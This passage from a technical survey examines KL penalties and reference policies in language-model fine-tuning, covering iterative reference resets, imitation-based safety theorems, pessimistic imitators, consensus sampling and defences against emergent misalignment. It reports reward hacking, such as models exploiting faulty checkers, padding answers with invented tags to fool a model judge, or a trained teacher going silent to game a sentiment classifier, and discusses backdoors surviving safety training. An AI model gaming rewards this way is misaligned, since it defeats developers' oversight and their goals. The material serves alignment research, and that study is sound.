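| Round | Equivalent β from the original | Exploit | True reward | KL from previous round | KL from original |
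|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1% | 0.549 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.587 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.574 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 55.8% | 0.310 | 0.61 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 92.4% | 0.057 | 0.34 | 6.15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.1% | 0.007 | 0.05 | 6.80 |

The KL divergences of the first three rounds add up to 0.83 nats, yet the third policy is 3.27 nats from the original, because KL divergences along a path don't limit the divergence between its ends. The per-round figure is also misleading in the fourth and fifth rounds, where it falls because the exploit has almost no probability left to gain. A developer who logged only the distance from the current reference could easily conclude that training had stabilized.

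Soft updates slow this process without stopping it. Suppose that after each fully optimised round the reference moves a share w of the way towards the current policy, measured in log probabilities. The policy after round T is then the same as the policy after one round against the original reference at strength β/(1 + w(T − 1)). With w = ½, the third round is equivalent to β = 0.5, so the true reward is 0.574, compared with 0.310 when w = 1. By the fifth round the equivalent β is 0.33 and the true reward has fallen to 0.310. Real soft updates average the weights of two networks at every step, so the formula describes them only roughly.

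### What a per-round limit promises

A limit on each round bounds the damage that one round can do. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality means that a round limited to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats can't lower average true reward by more than about 0.22. A developer who measures true reward after every round can undo a bad one by going back to the previous model.

Without such checks, small budgets compound. By the two-bin inequality, an event that the original policy produces once in a thousand responses can rise to 3.7%, 15%, 33% and then 54% over four rounds of 0.1 nats each. A single budget of 0.4 nats measured from the original policy would have held it to 11%. Caps on density ratios multiply across rounds, so three rounds with a cap of 10 allow a thousandfold increase.

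The developer's choice of what to check also matters. Between the first and second rounds in the example, true reward falls by only 0.013, which a noisy evaluation would probably miss. But a reviewer who read 100 responses from the second policy would find about 11 exploits.

### Updating the reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies both soft and hard updates to DPO, IPO and KTO (a related method whose loss treats gains and losses asymmetrically). The paper calls the results trust-region methods, after a family of algorithms that optimise within a limited region around the current solution.

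When DPO training starts from the reference, every preference pair has the same weight, λ = 0.5, and a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate its two responses. Part of the loss's curvature is proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is 0.25 at the start and only about 0.01 once λ has fallen to 0.01. DPO also often moves probability from both responses in a pair to responses outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the flat loss then makes this shift hard to reverse. Copying the current model into the reference sets λ back to 0.5 and restores the curvature.

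This is a plausible hypothesis about training, but restored curvature doesn't determine which way the model will move. The reset also restarts learning on pairs the model had already learned, including mislabelled ones. Over 100 runs on a small artificial problem, DPO with a fixed reference moved probability to responses outside the data, while both kinds of update reduced it.

GPT-4 compared TL;DR summaries from each updated method with those from its fixed-reference version on 500 prompts. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with hard updates every 512 steps, wins exceeded losses by 8.4 percentage points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15.0 for KTO. The standard error of these differences is about 4 points, so the DPO result is the least certain. With soft updates, the same model lost to its fixed-reference version by 7.8 points for DPO and 9.0 for IPO. On the 12-billion-parameter model,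 even hard updates lost to fixed-reference DPO, by 3.6 points.

The gains looked more consistent on Llama 3 8B. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for a version trained only with SFT on chat data and for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Method | SFT version: fixed | Soft | Hard | Instruct version: fixed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
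| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

However, the fixed-reference scores come from the SimPO paper, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. In tests by Liu, Lu and colleagues, two models trained with the same DPO recipe differed by 8 points, so differences between training runs could explain much of these gaps.

The comparison at equal KL is more informative. Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness, and plotted the average rating against KL from the original SFT model. The curves were similar at small distances, but quality began to fall sooner with a fixed reference, and the updated versions reached a higher peak. The β/T equivalence can't explain this, because if every round were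 fully optimised on a fixed reward, updating the reference would trace the same curve as lowering β.

### Why a reset might beat a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues looked for the missing explanation by studying RLHF with an explicit reward model. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On TL;DR, they used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label preferences and judge the results. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries.

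| Model | Fixed reference | Reset every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They then tested the equivalence by comparing a Pythia run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, the learned rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β on a matching schedule also helped, but less than resets.

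Their explanation is that once the learned reward levels off, further training settles the model where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. They found that the reward model made fewer mistakes about the policy's responses there, so the next round began with more accurate rewards. They also prove a link between sharp peaks in the learned reward and reward errors, but the proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and text doesn't obviously satisfy either condition.

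The benefit of resets did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Resets beat an ordinary KL penalty by half a point on the smallest Qwen model, but lost by half a point on the middle one and by 3.6 points on the largest. Ackermann and colleagues also ran DPO with an updated reference on TL;DR. It differed from plain DPO by between −1.4 and +1.8 points, which gives little support to the large gains in the earlier paper. They suggest that DPO benefits less from an updated reference because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

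### When new labels justify moving

The calculation changes if the developer refits the reward model between rounds. Let r̂_t be the learned reward in round t. The exponents add, so

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((r̂₁(y) + … + r̂_T(y))/β),

which is the policy from one round at β/T with the average of the T learned rewards. Errors that vary from round to round partly cancel in this average, but an error that recurs keeps its full size.

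Suppose labellers in the four-response example judge responses from the second round's policy and discover that the exploit is worthless. A third round with the corrected reward gives a true reward of 0.659, compared with 0.310 without the correction. But the exploit's share falls only from 10.9% to 5.9%, still 59 times its original rate, because the reference was trained for two rounds on the uncorrected reward. If the developer returns to the original reference and uses the corrected reward at the equivalent strength, β = 1/3, the true reward is 0.700 and the exploit's share is 0.02%.

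Fresh labels are a good reason to move the reference to the latest policy when they show that this policy behaves well. Labels on its responses also cover policies near it, so a penalty for diverging from it keeps training where the reward model has evidence. If the labels instead reveal an exploit that earlier rounds amplified, it makes more sense to correct the reward and start again from an older model.

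In *Mixed Preference Optimization*, Gou and Nguyen (2024) note that earlier iterative training, such as that of Llama 2, collected many new human labels each round, which is expensive. They updated the reference without new labels. They first trained a model with DPO on pairs that a reward model could easily distinguish, then used it as the reference for reinforcement learning on the remaining prompts. On TL;DR, the final model's average reward was 3.78, compared with 3.46 for reinforcement learning from the SFT model. The same reward model guided training and produced these scores, so the gain is clearer evidence of better optimisation than of better summaries.

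New labels from an automatic judge can also be wrong. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the current model wrote new responses, a reward model chose between them, and Fu and Xue reversed 10% of the choices at random to imitate noisy labels. The win rate over the SFT model peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the fall to errors that pass from one round's model into the next round's reference.

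Random reversals should partly cancel across rounds, though, so they may not be the main cause. The same reward model labelled every round, and any lasting bias in it would have accumulated. Fu and Xue's remedy works against either problem to some extent. They average the parameters of all the models so far, using learned coefficients, and make the result the next reference. This reached a win rate of 68.4%, compared with 63.0% when the coefficients collapsed onto a single model.

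### Anchoring a moving reference

An updated reference can lose the abilities that made it useful. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, found this with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they replaced the reference every 32 steps, the model stopped producing plausible images. They think the reference drifted so far from the pretrained model that staying close to the reference no longer kept the images realistic.

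Their solution was to limit how far the reference could move from the pretrained model. They estimate the divergence between the two on a few training images and stop updating the reference once it exceeds a threshold. The model in training can still move around the frozen reference. Combined with two changes to how training weights the steps of image generation, this raised the average win rate over the original model on five automatic measures from 69.4% to 78.8%. Those changes account for an unknown part of the gain. The collapse in the unanchored run is more important evidence here, although it comes from a single update interval in an image model.

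He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the original model in the penalty throughout. Their objective subtracts

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where π_t is the current policy at the start of an update and α is the weight on the original. As in the work on several references by Aminian and colleagues, the two penalties amount to a single one towards a weighted geometric mean, here π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) after rescaling. The best policy for each update is the usual tilt of that mean.

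When the reward is fixed, this limits how far repeated updates can move the policy from the original. Suppose the current policy tilts the original by exp(c · r̂). The next fully optimised update multiplies c by 1 − α and adds 1/β, so c approaches 1/(αβ). Repeated updates therefore converge to the policy that one round at strength αβ would produce. In the four-response example at β = 1, the true reward converges to 0.574 with a weight of α = ½. With α = 0.1, the constraint is eventually only as strong as one round at β = 0.1, and the exploit takes over. With α = 0, c grows without bound.

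He and colleagues turn the objective into a method called DAR. It fine-tunes the model on its own responses, giving more weight to those that score well and those that haven't become much more common than under π₀. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks, DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. At α = 0, the model wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never reached the end-of-response marker.

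The claim that DAR gains more reward for a given amount of KL is harder to assess, because the KL plotted for DAR is a weighted combination of the divergences from the original model and from its latest version. This combination multiplies the divergence from the original by α. With α = 0.1, a model 10 nats from the original and close to its latest version would appear at about 1 nat. The win rates and the failure at α = 0 are better evidence that the original model should keep some weight.

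### Resets and missing penalties in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models often train them for thousands of steps, and a fixed reference can slow their progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term may come to dominate the loss as training goes on, so that updates shrink. To fix this, it occasionally replaces the reference with a recent snapshot and restarts the optimiser. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also replaces the reference regularly, but does so to keep a reward for short reasoning from changing the model too fast. A model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Penalising distance from a recent snapshot slows each change but still allows the answers to become much shorter overall.

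Other developers set β to zero. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) does this, citing a 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues on the DAPO training recipe. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained without the penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two major 2026 releases from Chinese companies, also omit it. In his group's TMax recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none.

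Removing the penalty isn't safe for every starting model or task. *Scaling Up RL* finds that the case for removing it often applies to base models before SFT, where there is more reason to let the policy move away from its starting point. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this.

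Developers can drop the penalty partly because a program checks the answers. Suppose the checker is always right and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β falls towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate, which comes to 1.2 nats when p is 30%. More optimisation pressure brings the model closer to this policy and can't make its answers worse.

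A faulty checker is riskier, but a yes-or-no reward still limits the harm. An exploit that passes the check scores 1, the same as a correct answer, so ideal training preserves the reference policy's ratio of exploits to correct answers. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time and exploits the checker 0.1% of the time, exploits end up as about 1% of the answers. Most of the risk is on hard problems. If the reference solves a problem only once in a million attempts but still exploits the checker 0.1% of the time, exploits end up as 99.9% of the answers.

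*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a penalty towards a fixed reference limits how far the probability of exploiting the checker can change, but doesn't ensure that the change is for the better. The absolute probability stays low only if both the reference's exploit rate and the allowed KL divergence are small.

Ackermann and colleagues provide a direct comparison on GSM8K school mathematics problems. They trained the same small Qwen models once with rule-based checks and once with another language model as judge. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were actually correct. Their own proposal, gradient regularization, needs no reference policy and penalises large gradients to keep training in the flat regions that resets seemed to lead to.

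| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With rule-based checks, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and barely affected the larger one. With a model as judge, removing it cut the larger model's result from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models trained without regularization learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and invented tags. The researchers did not tune β for these runs, so the penalty might have worked better with a different value. Even so, the size of the drop is strong evidence that a developer shouldn't copy a recipe without a KL penalty from tasks with reliable checkers to tasks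 graded by a model.

### What clipping limits instead

Training without a KL penalty can still limit how fast the policy changes. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, and in many of its relatives, the model generates a batch of responses and then trains on them. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model generated the batch. If the token contributed to a good response and this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens to a token from a bad response if the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

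Clipping keeps the batch relevant, since responses from an older policy are a poor guide to a much newer one. It does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole of training, because each new batch comes from the updated policy, which becomes the new point of comparison. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of one in a billion could reach about 8% after 100 batches without exceeding the clipping range. He et al. see a conflict between this kind of limit and a fixed reference. As the current policy moves away from the original, fewer policies are close to both.

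According to Lambert, the distance between the model in training and the policy that generated its data has become the more pressing problem for agents that use tools. Their tasks can take more than 20 turns, and the model in training may change before an attempt ends. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. The training methods for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and a method called DPPO, ignore tokens for which the generating and training policies differ too much. This keeps training stable but does not protect against gradual drift from the original model.

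### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

When β is zero, the objective does not depend on the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting. With yes-or-no rewards, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score, including one that has lost all its other abilities.

In practice, reinforcement learning seems to avoid the worst of these policies. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost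 a good deal of it.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and partly forgot how to recognise clothing. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%. Lambert quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the toy experiment.

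Reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model because it learns from responses that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by removing negative examples, so that the model learned only from its own correct answers, and the results resembled those of GRPO. When they used SimPO to train on fixed examples, including negative ones, it behaved like SFT. They also calculated which correct labels in the digit task would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that closeness matters more than the choice of algorithm.

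Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on yes-or-no rewards without any penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. In the ideal case, a KL penalty approaches this same policy as β falls to zero. The proof assumes that the set of policies is convex, which is not true of neural networks. It also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted forgetting best in their experiments. They do not explain why a shift on one task should damage others, and they did not test the largest models.

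Measuring divergence from the starting model takes little compute, so it can be used with any training objective. A developer who resets or drops the reference can keep a copy of the starting model and compute the divergence between it and the current model on the prompts already in use. The KL term in the training log can't replace this measurement, because it returns to zero at every hard reset.

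## When the reference policy is a poor stand-in for trusted behaviour

Developers who penalise distance from a reference policy usually want the trained model to behave like people they trust, such as those who wrote the example answers. Nobody can compute the probability that those people would give a particular response, so the penalty uses a model trained to imitate them. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) distinguish the trusted policy from its imitator and ask whether penalising distance from the imitator also keeps the trained model close to the trusted policy.

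Training on demonstrations lowers KL(τ ‖ π_ref), where τ is the trusted policy and π_ref is the imitator. The penalty limits KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the trained model. Developers care about KL(π ‖ τ), but limits on the other two don't limit it. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

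Cohen and colleagues show this in an example with two possible outcomes. Suppose the trusted people never take some action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(τ ‖ π_ref) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the trusted people, because the model sometimes takes the action they never take.

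Copying the imitator would be fairly harmless here, but an optimiser can exploit the same gap. Suppose the trusted people would take the action once in a trillion times and the imitator once in a thousand. The imitator still looks excellent by forward KL, which is only 0.001 nats. A trained model can take the action 80% of the time while staying about 5 nats from the imitator, yet it is 21.6 nats from the trusted people. A 5-nat limit measured from the trusted people would have held the action to about 20%.

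Imitation theory gives only partial assurance that a cloned policy stays close to the expert it copies. Earlier results bounded the forward KL from the expert to the cloned policy, and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also bounds the reverse KL. The new bound for a given situation tightens only with more demonstrations of that situation. It also requires the expert to give every action some probability, so it doesn't apply to an expert who never takes certain actions.

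### Simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations

The main theorem in the paper by Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. The imitator starts with every computer program that might predict the demonstrators' next action. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average. No computer can run this procedure, but theorists use it as a standard for careful, open-minded prediction.

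Now suppose an agent with an imperfect reward function encounters an event that has never happened before. An event can be any property of the history so far that a program could check. One of their examples is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Choose any level of expected reward below the maximum, as the agent's own model of the world predicts it. The theorem guarantees that some policy exceeds that level while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most

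Δ = K(reward function) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits.

K(·) is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies something. The target is a number that tells the search for a good policy when to stop, and d is the length of the remaining code, including a planner. One bit is 0.69 nats. (The published formula divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which makes the stated bound about twice as loose.)

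The proof starts with any program that predicts the demonstrators. A second program behaves like the first until the event occurs, then searches for a high-reward policy and predicts that the demonstrators will follow it. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so demonstrations can't change the ratio of their weights. So when the event occurs, programs of the second kind hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. This limits the log ratio, and so the KL divergence, to Δ bits.

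The imitator has no data on how the demonstrators behave after such an event, so it assigns some probability to their starting to do something simple. Pursuing the reward is simple to describe, so the imitator gives it a small probability, which an optimiser can amplify. The bound doesn't depend on what the demonstrators would actually do. Waiting for the event also uses none of the agent's KL budget, because KL divergence adds up over time and the agent can copy the imitator until then.

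The formula doesn't include the amount of training data either. More data help only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is log₂(log₂ t), which rises by only one bit when the length of the history, t, grows from a million steps to a trillion.

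Their proof uses the time step. "Step T has arrived" is always a new event, and some enormous values of T, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the simple new event it guarantees may come only at a step no real system will reach. The practical worry depends on more ordinary kinds of novelty. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

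They also considered replacing KL with total variation distance, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. That would be worse because, even if the reference were the trusted policy itself, only the actions that maximise the flawed reward would become more likely.

### How large is the budget?

Cohen and colleagues don't estimate Δ. They call d small because it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but even a hundred characters of ordinary code take up 800 bits. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, and the imitator assigns the reward-seeking behaviour only the minimum probability of 2^(−1,000). By the earlier bound on rare events, a limit of 20 nats on each response would keep the behaviour's probability below 3%.

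By contrast, if a developer allows 20 nats for each of 35 tasks and the agent can pool them into a lifetime budget, it has enough to switch completely. A fixed penalty doesn't prevent the switch either. At β = 0.1, the agent incurs a one-time penalty of about 69 points of reward, which it recovers within 70 steps if the new behaviour earns an extra point per step. Capping the density ratio over the agent's whole life, as a quantilizer does, would protect much better, since a hundredfold increase in a probability of 2^(−1,000) is still negligible.

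The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists. Training would have to find it, which takes a very capable planner if the reward is hard to obtain. A neural network also doesn't keep a list of every possible program. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but how well the approximation holds in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

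### The silent teacher

They looked for the same pattern in a real model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, without instruction tuning. The model in training played a teacher in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

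Mixtral was also the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant KL penalty, but couldn't find a good setting. At low values, the penalty didn't restrain the model once it had found a high-reward strategy, and at higher values the model learned nothing. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

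With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The model also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it made the student silent less reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget moving towards silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat model's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat model's in 85%.

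Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Later empty replies added almost none, presumably because Mixtral assigns high probability to more empty turns once the transcript is full of them. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The average divergence per token had halved, so a developer who tracked only that number would have thought the longer conversations were safer.

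Cohen and colleagues argue that the trained teacher is probably further from real people than from Mixtral. A 10-nat budget is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it once in about 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing that often. This is plausible, but nobody measured how often real teachers do so. The 10-nat model was also silent only part of the time, which weakens the comparison.

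They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's inference that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. They also consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to test the theorem directly. The result shows that a modest budget is enough to produce a lasting change of behaviour. It can't show how much of the damage came from poor imitation, because no run used the trusted policy itself as the reference, and a reward for positive sentiment is easy to exploit under any reference.

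### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the imitator, using a method that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda published in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

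Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 60%, 38% and 2%. The pessimistic imitator chooses A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, never chooses C, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the two models equally would give C a probability of 1%, which an optimiser could amplify.

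If the true model of the demonstrators is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Its log ratios are therefore at least as large as theirs, so

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ).

A budget measured from this imitator is also a budget measured from the trusted people. The 2022 paper proves that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the cut-off for inclusion is below δ times that model's prior weight. That weight is tiny for complicated demonstrators, so the cut-off must be very low and the set must include many unlikely models, which makes disagreement more common.

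Someone has to be available to answer the agent's requests. The 2022 paper also proves that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite, so requests must eventually become rare, though not necessarily soon. For example, the sum would be finite if the probability fell only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of steps, but the agent would still ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps. A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a first approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might leave out the one model that matters.

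In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that rewards are also hard to extend to new situations. The first reader answered that rewards extend further than behaviour, since a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognising every step as something they might do. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance and aim for a system that is moderately superhuman and avoids catastrophe. The objection is a good argument against using imitation as the only safeguard, but it is not a reason to trust an ordinary imitator.

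Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee without a KL penalty. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, a new situation could raise its rewards only slightly but, as far as it knows, could lower them a lot. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to trigger an event that is simple to describe, so it never causes a catastrophe that is simple to describe and that its mentors always avoid.

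The required L doubles with each extra bit of the event's complexity. For a 100-bit event it is more than 10^30, even ignoring a constant in the theorem. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on how often the mentor has to step in for safety is proportional to L, so at that value the limit is too high to be useful. The agent also isn't computable, and it avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty. They add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

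### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

The ideal imitator allows too wide a range of actions in unfamiliar situations, but real imitators can allow too narrow a range. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this with simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their imitators were neural networks that output a normal distribution over movements, with a mean and a variance for each situation. Fitting such a network to demonstrations doesn't train it to express uncertainty elsewhere. The predicted variance shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, making the network most confident in the situations it had learned least about, and it kept shrinking as training went on.

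This makes the KL penalty grow very large. If the two policies have the same variance σ² and their means differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). For a difference of 0.5, that is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ², so the penalty pulls the model hardest towards the imitator's guesses where those guesses are worst.

Rudner and colleagues fixed an imitator's mean predictions, which earned 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only its variance. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and training slowed down or failed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, because it only stops the imitator from becoming too certain and doesn't make it less certain away from its data, as it should be.

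Their solution was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones and whose uncertainty grows as the similarity falls. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, the trained policy reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of the number the best earlier method needed. In another test on the same task, they compared imitators that had identical means and differed only in how they estimated variance. The Gaussian process led to nearly 100% success, while ensembles and other neural network methods reached at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty estimates caused the difference. The main drawback is computation, since each training pass with 15,000 recorded steps took almost four times as long as with a neural network. That is acceptable for a few demonstrations of a robot task, but the method wouldn't scale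 to the amount of text used to train a language model.

The two remedies treat uncertainty in opposite ways. A Gaussian process weakens the penalty where demonstrations are missing, which encourages the model to explore, while the pessimistic imitator makes the model stop and ask. Exploration is sensible in a simulator, where a robot can fail thousands of times without doing harm, but it would give an agent the most freedom in exactly the situations that worry Cohen and colleagues.

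### When the reference itself may be unsafe

Matching the reference policy exactly does not make a model safe if the reference is itself dangerous. For example, the reference might contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can survive later safety training. A KL penalty towards a reference with a backdoor makes the backdoor harder to remove, because it penalises the trained model for behaving differently from the reference when the trigger appears.

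*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a way to combine several models when a developer doesn't know which are safe. The algorithm draws a response from a model chosen at random and computes that response's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whichever those are. If two of three models write a planted security flaw once in a million responses and the third always does, the algorithm with s = 2 and R = 4 writes one at most four times in a million.

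With s = 1, the rule favours responses according to the lowest probability any model gives them. This is much like the pessimistic imitator, except that it can run on a computer. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and at R = 4 it always gave an answer.

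Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long text, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain. This problem seems serious, since Ye and colleagues measured a divergence of 456 nats between two chat models of the same family. Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they learned from the same people, because the models could all allow the same simple behaviour in a situation that none of those people faced.

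### Holding fine-tuning close to an aligned model

A company that lets customers fine-tune its chat model has an easier problem, because the policy it trusts is a model it can run. The company fears emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They assumed the original was aligned, and its misalignment rate on their general questions was only 0.08%.

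They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The loss was the usual imitation loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same examples. GPT-4o mini then judged answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table shows the percentage of answers judged misaligned. It also includes their own alternative, which mixes in 5% ordinary harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the aligned model does.

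| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: mixed data | In domain: no defence | In domain: KL penalty | In domain: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
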